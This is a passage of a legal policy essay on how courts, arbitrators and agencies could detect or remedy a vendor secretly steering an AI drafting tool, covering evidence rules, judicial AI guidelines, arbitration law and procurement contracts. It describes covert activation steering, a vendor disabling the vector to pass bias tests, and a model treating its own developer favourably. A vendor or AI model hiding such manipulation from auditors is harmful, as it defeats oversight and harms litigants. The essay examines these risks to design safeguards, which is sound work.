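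On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to seek another round of public comment yet. It planned to put the revised draft to AI specialists and practising lawyers at a conference in the autumn. Furman reported this to the parent body, the Standing Committee, for its meeting on 3 and 4 June. The rule stayed with the advisory committee for further study.

The advisory committee scheduled its autumn meeting for 15 October in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Public attention then focused mainly on deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI. The next day, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported a warning from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could challenge US courts, though it noted that few cases had been reported.

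The project may not survive. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI. To republish Rule 707, the advisory committee would need approval from the Standing Committee, which is scheduled to meet on 5 January 2027. The rule could not take effect before December 2029.

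Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the delay may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. Waiting could work for AI evidence that people recognise and challenge, but it would work badly for secret steering, because courts will have no disputes to record if nobody notices the steering vector.

### Where the rules don't apply

Even a stronger Rule 707 would not apply to many of the decisions that a steered tool could affect. Rule 1101 exempts federal sentencing, bail, probation revocation, grand jury and warrant proceedings, among others, from most of the evidence rules. At sentencing, a federal judge can rely on information that would be inadmissible at trial if it has "sufficient indicia of reliability to support its probable accuracy". A risk score like the one in *Loomis* could therefore reach a federal sentencing judge without having to satisfy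 Rule 702. State courts have their own evidence rules, many modelled on the federal ones.

Most agency hearings have even looser rules of evidence. In formal federal hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies receive any oral or documentary evidence, though they should exclude material that is irrelevant or needlessly repetitive. The decision must rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence". A claimant could argue that a steered report falls short of that standard, but only if she knew about the steering.

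The Supreme Court has also declined to require access to an expert's underlying data in every case. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an agency judge denied a former construction worker disability benefits for part of the period he claimed, relying on an expert's testimony about how many jobs he could still do. The expert had drawn on her own private surveys and declined to hand them over. The Court held that her refusal did not automatically stop her testimony from counting as substantial evidence, and left judges to weigh such refusals case by case. An agency could cite the decision if its vendor refused to open a tool for inspection, although a human expert, unlike a tool, can answer questions about her method at the hearing.

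The Department of Justice has been preparing a survey of the administrative law judges who conduct many federal hearings. The survey might lead to guidance for them, according to the minutes in Furman's report. It concerns fake evidence from the parties, such as forged medical reports in benefits claims, so it probably won't reveal much about changes to an agency's own tools.

Evidence law does not cover a tool like Nevada's, because the tool drafts the ruling and nobody offers the draft as evidence. Nobody therefore has to prove that the draft is authentic or reliable, and evidence law gives the claimant no notice or chance to object. The same is true when a judge privately consults a chatbot, so any protection in that case has to come from duties of disclosure.

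### The English presumption

Courts in England and Wales start from the opposite position, presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on a document it produced. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and the courts fell back on an older presumption about mechanical instruments.

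The Law Commission, which had recommended the repeal, reasoned that most computer errors are either obvious at once or caused by someone entering the wrong data. An error caused by slight steering fits neither description, because the report on the engineer's code would look normal and both programs would have gone into the tool exactly as their authors wrote them.

An English court might well insist on an expert before accepting a report like this one, but the presumption could still spare the company from proving that the computer that produced it was reliable. The engineer would have the harder task until she produced evidence of a fault, and then the company would have to prove the computer's reliability. The vendor could also argue that the computer was working properly, since it ran the steering code exactly as written.

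The US committee's draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), also places the first burden on the challenger. A party who says that AI fabricated an item would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Only then would the proponent have to persuade the judge that the item is probably genuine. At the May meeting, the Justice Department's representative asked how anyone could meet the initial burden if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but said clues could come from elsewhere, such as the device where the item was found. The engineer would likewise have to look for evidence outside the report, perhaps a version number that doesn't match the study or a former employee of the vendor.

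The presumption is practical because so much evidence now passes through computers that proving that every machine works properly would slow down even simple cases. But the Horizon scandal showed that it can harm people who have no means of finding the fault. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The call closed that April with the presumption still in force. Anyone drafting a replacement would face the same problem as the drafters of Rule 707, which is how to cover complex software without also demanding proof for every text message and photograph.

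After the *Bates* judgment, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, recommended a middle course in which a party relying on a computer would first have to disclose its known faults and show how the operator records and manages changes to the system. In the engineer's case, the company would have to answer questions about changes before she had any evidence of steering, though the answer would depend on whether the vendor had recorded the vector and was willing to admit it.

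## What must be disclosed when a judge or arbitrator uses the tool?

The rules of evidence don't cover a tool that a judge consults privately, so a litigant may never learn that the judge used one. Judges keep their drafts and notes confidential, and courts almost never let a lawyer question a judge about how she reached a decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court extended similar protection to a cabinet secretary who had decided a regulatory case.

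Many judges already use these tools. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* cites a Northwestern University study in which 60% of the federal judges surveyed had used AI for judicial work. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), one in three judges permits AI use in chambers and one in four has no official policy. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that a Florida magistrate judge told a conference he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question.

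Outsiders tend to learn that a court has used AI when something goes visibly wrong. In October 2025, two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders that misidentified people and misquoted state law. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) notes that they were answering an inquiry from Senator Chuck Grassley. A draft steered by a hidden modification would not have prompted that inquiry if its names and quotations had been accurate.

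Litigants in England and Wales may soon have to disclose more about their use of AI than judges do. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has recommended that people declare to the court any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

### What the courts' own rules require

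England and Wales has the most centralised system for approving tools. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, judges may use only approved products, which must store data in the UK and have web access switched off. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* adds that AI may not determine outcomes or displace the judge's reasoning, and that a central group chaired by the lead AI judge must assess new products and uses in advance. Adding a steering vector to an approved product might not count as a new product or use, so the vendor could make the change without another assessment.

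The statement supplements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which also applies to clerks and judicial assistants. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* summarises the guidance as favouring AI for summaries and administrative work but not for legal research or analysis. Judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, and under the guidance the same is true when they use AI. The guidance's glossary defines "alignment" as any process that brings AI systems into line with organisational goals or ethical principles. Steering a model toward a vendor's goals would fit that definition, but the definition creates no duty to report it.

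Quebec's four levels of court adopted stricter limits on 31 August 2026. Under the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, judges should not use generative AI to reason about the law, assess evidence or credibility, determine an outcome, or write the analytical part of a ruling. They may consider using it to correct the language of their own texts (though not draft judgments), build a chronology from events they have already identified, find information in a specified document, or write purely descriptive summaries. A tool may assist with descriptive selection, which reports who said what and in what order, but not with normative selection, which determines what is relevant or credible.

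That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Any summary of a six-hour hearing omits most of it, and steering could affect which parts the tool omits. A judge who checks each sentence against the recording will catch a false statement more easily than an omission.

The Quebec guidelines don't require judges to tell the parties anything. An optional checklist covers whether the use would withstand a "hypothetical disclosure" without harming public confidence, and whether the judge formed her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. The guidelines warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions, but they don't warn about changes made by a vendor.

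They also note that judges had no approved institutional tool at the time. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) explains that the court had earlier run a pilot because several judges were already using AI tools on their own. The court voluntarily disclosed some of the pilot's inference-time modifications. Its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) tells the public that the chatbots had special instructions to make them more predictable and would automatically refuse to draft judgments, interpret texts or give legal opinions. A court can therefore describe how it has modified a tool without revealing any judge's deliberations.

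The US federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since 31 July 2025. The judiciary has not published it, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report that further guidance could come within a year. The fullest public account is a letter to Senator Grassley from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). According to the letter, the guidance advises judges to consider whether to disclose their use of AI and to whom. It also advises them not to delegate core functions such as deciding cases, to verify all AI output independently, and to take extreme care with novel legal questions. It suggests that courts consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools.

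California's binding disclosure rule does not cover judges when they decide cases. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires every court that doesn't ban generative AI to have a policy covering its staff's work and judges' work outside adjudication. The policy must require a label identifying the AI system on any work given to the public that "consists entirely of generative AI outputs", so one paragraph written by a person would be enough to avoid the label. For adjudication, there is only a standard that a judge "should consider whether to disclose" AI use in content for the public.

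Six commenters asked the task force behind the rule to ban AI in adjudicative work such as writing opinions. In the report attached to Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), the task force replied that the ethics code probably already forbids judges to let AI decide issues or write their opinions. It also found a ban hard to draft, because banning AI from any task that might affect a decision's substance would rule out ordinary legal research tools and even some grammar checkers. These are sensible objections to a ban, but they don't explain why a judge who uses AI in a ruling shouldn't have to tell the parties.

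| | England and Wales | Quebec | US federal courts | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Support for judges, not decisions or reasoning | Language help, chronologies, descriptive summaries, searches in a fixed document | Mostly left to each court, with a warning against delegating core functions | In adjudication, left to the judge and the ethics code |
| Telling the parties | No general duty to describe preparatory work | No duty | Judges should consider it | Judges should consider it |
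| Approval of tools | A central group assesses new products and uses | No approved tool in August 2026 | Local approval encouraged | Each court sets its own policy |
| Vendor's duty to report changes | None reported | None | None in the public summary | None |

Quebec's guidelines and California's rule and standard do not mention changes to a model's internals, and neither do the public accounts of the English safeguards and the US guidance.

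*Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), offers the parties the strongest protection. It gives them the right to know which elements of a decision AI assisted. Under the guidelines, courts should be able to verify a vendor's algorithms and training data through continuing audits, and should use only models that reveal their internal decision-making, a standard that commercial language models would struggle to meet. But the list of terms for vendor contracts doesn't include notice of changes to the model. A litigant with these rights might learn that AI had summarised the evidence, but not that someone had altered the model. The guidelines are also advisory, unlike the EU AI Act, which has its own rules for AI that assists judges.

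### Private influence over legal interpretation

Some US judges have asked chatbots what ordinary people mean by a word in a contract or statute. Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, did so in a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and again in a case about whether threatening someone at gunpoint was "physical restraint".

Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that when judges use AI to interpret legal text, private companies gain influence over what the law means. They say that developers shape a model's answers through training, hidden instructions and filters, and have business interests in how courts read statutes and contracts. Outsiders can't reliably detect subtle changes, so a company could tilt the model's interpretations in its own favor in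 lawsuits without anyone noticing.

In one test, OpenAI's o3-mini refused to suggest existing legislation that could serve as a model for a law narrowly targeting large technology companies like OpenAI. When asked the same about Anthropic, a competitor, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act. This shows that a model can treat its own developer differently, which a judge would need to worry about in a case involving that developer. However, it is an anecdote about one model and doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI intended the difference.

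One counterargument is that judges already rely on law clerks, who research and draft for them. Curl and colleagues reply that judges vet, hire and employ their clerks, whereas a company can alter a commercial model at any time. Another counterargument is that private companies also publish dictionaries. They answer that a dictionary only defines a word, while a chatbot can apply the word to the facts of the case, which tempts the judge to defer more. A printed dictionary also stays the same after the judge has cited it, so both sides can consult the same edition, but they may not be able to query the same version of a chatbot.

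Running a tool on the court's own systems reduces this risk only partly. New Jersey's courts built an internal tool on a public language model, and Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* quotes their administrative director calling it "fully protected within the judiciary infrastructure". This setup protects the data, as Nevada's encryption keys do, but an outside company may still be able to change the model.

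### Is the judge's own check enough?

The usual reply to Curl and colleagues is that a judge who checks the output still makes the decision. English and Quebec judges remain fully responsible for their rulings whatever tool they use. The reply is convincing for citations, dates and quotations, which a judge can compare with a source. It is weaker when the tool suggests that a witness was evasive or that one reading of a contract is more natural, because the judge can compare the suggestion only with her own opinion, which the tool may already have influenced.

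The size of the problem depends on how much drafts change rulings. For a set of close cases, roughly:

share of rulings changed = share of drafts that steering flips × (chance the judge denies after a draft denial − chance she denies after a draft grant)

Suppose steering flips 20% of drafts in close cases from "grant" to "deny", as in the earlier worked example. If the judge denies 60% of these cases after reading a draft denial and 35% after reading a draft grant, steering changes 5% of the rulings (20% × 25 percentage points), or 50 in every 1,000. The number would be zero if the judge ignored the drafts and 200 if the judge always signed them.

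Nobody appears to have measured that difference for judges reading steered drafts, but researchers have studied how judges respond to risk scores. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that showing judges a risk score had little overall effect on their bail decisions in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that risk scores did influence sentences in Virginia, but that judges often departed from them, particularly to be lenient with young defendants.

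Other experiments are less reassuring. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled 9 proposed an average of 7.8 months, and those who rolled 3 proposed 5.3. In a 2024 study by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, people without legal training judged whether defendants were guilty with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy most when they saw it before forming their own view.

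I think these results support a limited version of the reply. Experienced judges don't automatically follow a score, so 200 changed rulings in 1,000 would be a pessimistic estimate. But the bail and sentencing studies only tested a number on a form. A fluent draft with reasons could be more persuasive, though it could also give a careful judge more to disagree with.

It probably matters a lot whether the judge decides the case before using the tool. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, some judges interviewed for a report by the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute had tried drafting opinions with AI, but only after deciding the case independently. Quebec's checklist recommends the same order for the limited uses it allows. A judge who follows it can compare her own conclusion with the tool's. Steering could still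 change the reasons in the draft, though, and those reasons may guide later cases. The two federal judges whose staff issued faulty orders said the drafts had skipped their chambers' normal review, so a rule requiring review doesn't guarantee it happens.

### Existing duties that could apply

Judges already have duties meant to keep hidden influences out of a case. Most US states base these duties on the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, which restricts private communications about a pending case. A judge may consult her own staff without telling the parties, but before getting written advice on the law from a disinterested outside expert, she must notify the parties and let them object and respond. Whether parties are entitled to know about an AI tool could therefore depend on whether it is more like a clerk or an outside expert. Curl and colleagues' points about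 vetting and control suggest that a commercial model is closer to an outside expert, though not a disinterested one if its vendor has a stake in the case.

The code also requires a judge who receives a private communication by accident to promptly tell the parties what it contained and give them a chance to respond. The same remedy would make sense if a judge learned that a vendor had steered her tool to favour one side. She could disclose the change, share the affected output and hear argument on it. But this works only after someone has told her about the steering.

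The ban on independent factual research applies more directly. A judge who asks a chatbot how often banks lose manual payments is gathering facts outside the record, and Quebec's guidelines discourage this when the parties have had no chance to contest the answer. The ban doesn't clearly apply to a judge who asks the tool to analyse records already in evidence, as the judge in *Absa Bank v Masina* did. That judge disclosed his use of the tool only in the judgment, so the borrower had no chance to respond before losing the case.

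Recusal, in which a judge withdraws from a case, is a poor remedy because the problem lies with the tool. US law requires federal judges to withdraw if someone could reasonably question their impartiality. In *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court agreed that a judgment should be set aside because the trial judge sat on the board of a university with an interest in the outcome, even though he had not been conscious of that interest during the trial. A litigant could cite the case to argue that bias in a tool matters even when the judge is unaware of it. But in *Liljeberg* the judge himself had the connection, and a court might not extend the rule to software. When a law clerk has a conflict of interest, courts usually keep the clerk off the case and let the judge continue. Barring a vendor's tool from cases in which the vendor has an interest would follow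 the same logic.

The duty to give reasons lets a higher court check whether the law and evidence support a ruling. This exposes citations to invented cases well. But when a dispute is close, the judge could write sound reasons for either outcome, so a ruling steered by a hidden modification to the tool could survive an appeal.

### Arbitration

Arbitrators get their authority from the parties' agreement, which gives the parties more freedom to insist on a particular tool but leaves them fewer grounds for appeal. In April 2026, the Superior Court of Québec set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied on non-existent authorities that were central to his reasoning, as BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) explains. The judge held that an arbitrator can't delegate his decision-making power to a third party, much less to a language model, according to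 The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*. The losing side could prove its case by looking up the citations, but looking up citations would not reveal hidden steering if the award cited real authorities.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of arbitration, went further in November 2025 by launching an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The system organises the claims and evidence, lets the parties check its summary of their positions, and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award. The AAA planned to extend the service to other kinds of dispute.

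The AAA told prospective users that it had built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, using the reasoning in more than 1,500 of its construction awards. Parties therefore knew more than most litigants do, including that AI would draft the award. But this disclosure didn't identify which version of the model, instructions and settings would run on a particular day. Each side can check the summary and correct omissions, which would catch some effects of steering, but not steering that acts later, when the system weighs the claims.

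Suppose a party discovers that someone had secretly steered the system before it drafted the award. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a US court can set an award aside only on narrow grounds, and an ordinary mistake of law or fact isn't one of them. Four grounds could be relevant:

- **Fraud.** If the winning side arranged the steering, this would be the strongest argument. Courts generally require clear proof of a fraud that the loser couldn't have discovered earlier and that relates to an issue in the case. If the vendor acted alone, the winner would argue that it had not obtained the award by fraud.
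- **Evident partiality.** The Act refers to partiality "in the arbitrators". The human arbitrator was impartial, so the loser would have to persuade the court that the software counts as an arbitrator or that its bias became the human's.
- **Misconduct that prejudiced a party's rights.** The loser could argue that the steering denied her a fair hearing, even though the human arbitrator didn't know about it.
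- **Exceeding powers.** The parties agreed to one system and got another. This argument is only as good as the description in their agreement, and the other side would reply that they had really agreed to a decision by the human who signed the award.

The closest precedent may be *Move, Inc. v. Citigroup Global Markets* (2016). Move lost an arbitration and learned years later that the chairman of the arbitration panel had falsely claimed to be a lawyer. A federal appeals court set the award aside because the deception had deprived Move of a fair hearing. A secretly steered AI system is similar because the parties accepted a decision-maker that was falsely described. The analogy is weaker if the human arbitrator reviewed the system's draft thoroughly, because the parties then got a qualified decision-maker as well as a faulty tool.

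The deadline is another obstacle, because the Act gives a party three months to challenge an award and a hidden change could easily stay hidden for longer. In *Move*, the court allowed a late challenge because the company couldn't reasonably have discovered the lie in time, but not every US court would do the same. Parties who want a firmer basis for a challenge could name the approved version of the system in their agreement, require a record of what ran, and state that the arbitrator has no power to issue an award drafted by any other version.

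## What can agencies and regulators already require of vendors?

An agency can set conditions on the AI system in its contract with a vendor, as the parties to an arbitration can in their agreement. Regulators can sometimes demand documents before anyone has proved a fault, which a claimant usually can't do. None of the US and EU provisions below mentions activation steering, so their usefulness here depends on whether their general requirements would reveal a hidden steering vector.

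### The record behind an agency's decision

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal court can set aside an agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that this includes an action for which the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A steering vector that favours a vendor's other customers would be such a factor, so a claimant who could prove the steering would have a strong case.

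Proof is difficult because the court normally reviews only the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided. For a benefits appeal, that means the application, the evidence, the hearing transcript and the ruling. The Act doesn't expressly require agencies to include the tool's version, prompt or settings, though some reformers want to change that. Agencies also tend to leave out drafts and internal deliberations, and could argue that an AI draft is one of these. Even an agency that included all of this material would omit a vector it didn't know about.

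Under *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), courts allow inquiries beyond the record after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), evidence from outside the original record helped persuade the Supreme Court that the government had contrived its reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. But officials who relied on a secretly steered tool would sincerely believe the reasons they gave, so the claimant would need evidence about the vendor, such as a significant result from an outside test.

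Agencies have to reveal more about their models when they make general rules than when they decide individual cases. In 2007, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' hours because the agency had not explained its crash-risk model in time for public comment. That duty comes from the public's right to comment on proposed rules, so it doesn't directly help someone challenging a single benefits ruling.

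The Act covers only federal agencies. Nevada's unemployment appeals fall under state law, but federal law requires the state to provide a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal as a condition of funding. The US Department of Labor can stop the money if a state denies benefits to people entitled to them in a substantial number of cases. It also has states score a small random sample of appeal hearings for quality. A reviewer might notice a ruling that ignored the evidence, but the sample is far too small to reveal a five-point fall in the grant rate.

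### The defence that software only displays information

An agency can also argue that its software had no effect on the decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), the Federal Court of Canada accepted this argument about Chinook, the spreadsheet tool whose records the immigration department deleted every day. The judge found that Chinook, "at least in its current iteration", does not influence officers by "reworking or making characterizations about the evidence".

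Fatemah Mehrara, the Iranian applicant, won anyway. The officer had refused her a study permit partly because her plans supposedly made no sense, but hadn't addressed her detailed account of how a management course would help her run a workshop. That error was visible in the officer's reasons, so the court didn't need Chinook's records. If a steered tool had written a more careful refusal, she would have lost this argument.

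The defence is much weaker for a language model, because a model that summarises a hearing or drafts a ruling reworks the evidence by design, whereas Chinook arranges existing information in columns. Mehrara's file had no "risk indicators", which are warnings based on patterns in past applications, but the judge also warned that Chinook's records could matter in other cases, particularly where Chinook shows an officer such indicators.

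Even Chinook may do more than display information, because it offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal. Cen and colleagues explain that an officer who doubts an applicant's honesty must give the applicant a chance to respond, but an officer who finds the evidence insufficient can refuse without doing so. In another case, Mehrara's lawyer argued that the standard wording disguises doubts about honesty as doubts about the sufficiency of the evidence.

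The court decided which records were relevant based on what the application for review alleged, and Mehrara's main complaint was that the reasons didn't fit her evidence. An applicant who suspects steering and wants the tool's records should therefore allege from the start that the tool affected the outcome. The court also kept the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence, even when the officer viewed the file through software. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that, under this ruling, people are entitled to know "not much at all" about an agency's use of AI, though it doubts that Chinook counts as AI.

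The same defence can backfire when an organisation has promised that a person will decide. UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, said its nH Predict tool only guided decisions about patients' care after a hospital stay. According to Cen and colleagues, the patients' contract claims could proceed because the company's policies promised that physicians would decide. A claimant could make a similar argument against an agency if the law requires a referee to decide and the referee signs every draft unread.

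### Federal rules for high-impact AI

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for high-impact uses of AI, meaning those in which AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Before using such a tool, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the people who oversee it, and give the people it affects access to human review and appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the tool, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

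The monitoring requirement comes closest to exposing steering because it expressly covers changes to a system after deployment. However, the memo lets the agency choose how to monitor. If the agency has no access to the model or source code, it may rely on outside tests, which can't show that a steering vector caused a change in the answers.

The memo also dropped its 2024 predecessor's requirement that agencies notify people, with some exceptions, when AI contributed to a decision against them. Under the current memo, a claimant may have a right to human review without learning that AI was involved.

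### What agencies must request, and what they may

A second memo covers purchases of language models. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, implements an executive order against "woke AI". Under the memo, agencies must write two principles into new contracts. Truth-seeking requires a model to give truthful, objective answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality, among other things, bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into the model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

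A vector that tilted a tool toward one political party's view of welfare would break the neutrality principle, and the exception for visible judgments would not apply if the vector was hidden. A vector that favoured the vendor's customers is harder to classify, because the vendor could say its motive was commercial, not ideological. In that case, the agency would do better to argue under the truth-seeking principle that the tool no longer analysed the evidence objectively.

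To check compliance, agencies must request some information from every vendor and may request more if the planned use calls for it.

| Information | Must or may request | Would it expose steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Must | No, it covers what customers may do |
| Summary "cards" on the model, system or data | Must | Only if the developer mentions it |
| User guides and a way to report bad answers | Must | Perhaps, if users notice a pattern |
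| System prompts | May | No, the vector is not in the prompt |
| Types of output that filters block | May | No |
| Actions that affect factual accuracy | May | Perhaps, if the vendor counts steering as one |
| Results and methods of bias tests | May | Only if the vendor tested the steered version for the right bias |
| Extra controls added by a vendor that didn't develop the model | May | Yes, if the vendor answers fully |

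The last item is the most useful because it covers "additional controls to modify an LLMs output". A steering vector fits that description, although the examples given are classifiers, system prompts, retraining and filters. But the item doesn't apply to a company that sells its own model, such as Google if it sold a federal agency a tool built on Gemini. An agency could still ask such a company about steering if the question relates to truthfulness or neutrality, because the optional items are only examples.

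The memo advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder to find a steering vector hidden in a bias term. An agency could follow the advice and still ask for a hash of the weights, which reveals nothing usable about them. A footnote suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components.

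In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy finds several more gaps. Vendors may evaluate their own models, and the memo sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. The card for Grok 4.1, for example, does not contain the word "bias". Users' complaints can go to the vendor alone, so an agency might never see a pattern of suspicious answers. Agencies must amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and many of the largest AI companies already had contracts.

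The criticism of self-evaluation matters most for steering, because a vendor could switch off a hidden steering vector, run its bias tests, and report the results accurately.

The memo doesn't bind courts or state agencies. It also exempts national security systems, as well as models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Putting the duty in a contract

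The Department of Energy has already turned the memo into contract language. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, contains a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. The clause also binds subcontractors at every level, so it would cover a company that hosts the model for the vendor. It does not yet apply to the contractors that run the department's laboratories and other sites.

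Under the clause, the vendor must give written notice before making material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content-moderation settings if the changes are reasonably likely to affect the factuality, neutrality or safety of the answers. A vendor could argue that adding a steering vector changes none of these. It leaves the architecture and training data as they were, and a vector that makes a tool deny more claims is neither a safety policy nor a content-moderation setting.

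Other parts of the clause might fill the gap. If the tool builds on another company's model, the vendor must describe its modifications and their likely effects when the department asks for a report. The department can also ask for the system prompts. The vendor must re-verify compliance every year and provide features for logging and auditing interactions, but a log of questions and answers would not contain the vector.

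The clause makes compliance a condition of payment. If the vendor breaks it and doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold money, suspend parts of the tool or pursue termination. M-26-04 similarly tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns vendors that failing to meet material requirements could also make them liable under the False Claims Act.

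The False Claims Act may be the most promising US route to discovering steering, because it rewards insiders. It penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, and an employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf. If the case succeeds, the employee usually receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. An engineer who had seen a steering vector could therefore profit from revealing it. The engineer would have to show that the vendor knew it was breaking a requirement and that the breach mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that labelling a requirement as a condition of payment does not settle whether a breach mattered.

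The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives its customers, for example by advertising a model as unmodified while steering it. During an investigation, the commission can demand documents and written answers before it has proved anything. It therefore avoids the problem that stops many claimants, who need evidence to obtain evidence, but someone still has to give it a reason to investigate.

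### Excluding a vendor that can alter its model

Agencies can sometimes bar a vendor altogether under a 2018 procurement law, which covers suppliers whose technology poses a "supply chain risk" to national security. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Pentagon's use of this power against Anthropic by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

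Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a term that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's reasons for the label included the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The D.C. Circuit majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones.

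Under the statute, a supply chain risk includes the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its function. The majority held that the vendor's motive is irrelevant. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, and said the law was not meant for a contractor's open and honest restrictions.

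Secretly steering a government tool would probably count as manipulation on either reading, although the case did not involve hidden steering or adjudication. The judges disagreed about restrictions that Anthropic had announced, whereas a hidden steering vector would be designed to deceive.

Even so, few benefits agencies could use this law. The agency head must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the hearing that the Pentagon could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. That argument failed against the Pentagon but would be stronger against an agency that decides unemployment claims. The law also lets the government act on a risk without establishing whether anyone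 changed the model, so an exclusion might leave past steering undiscovered.

The majority's point about new versions applies less to adjudication. An army may need the latest model, but a benefits agency could keep an approved version for a year and update only the statutes and rulings that the tool retrieves. It would then have a fixed model to test and replay.

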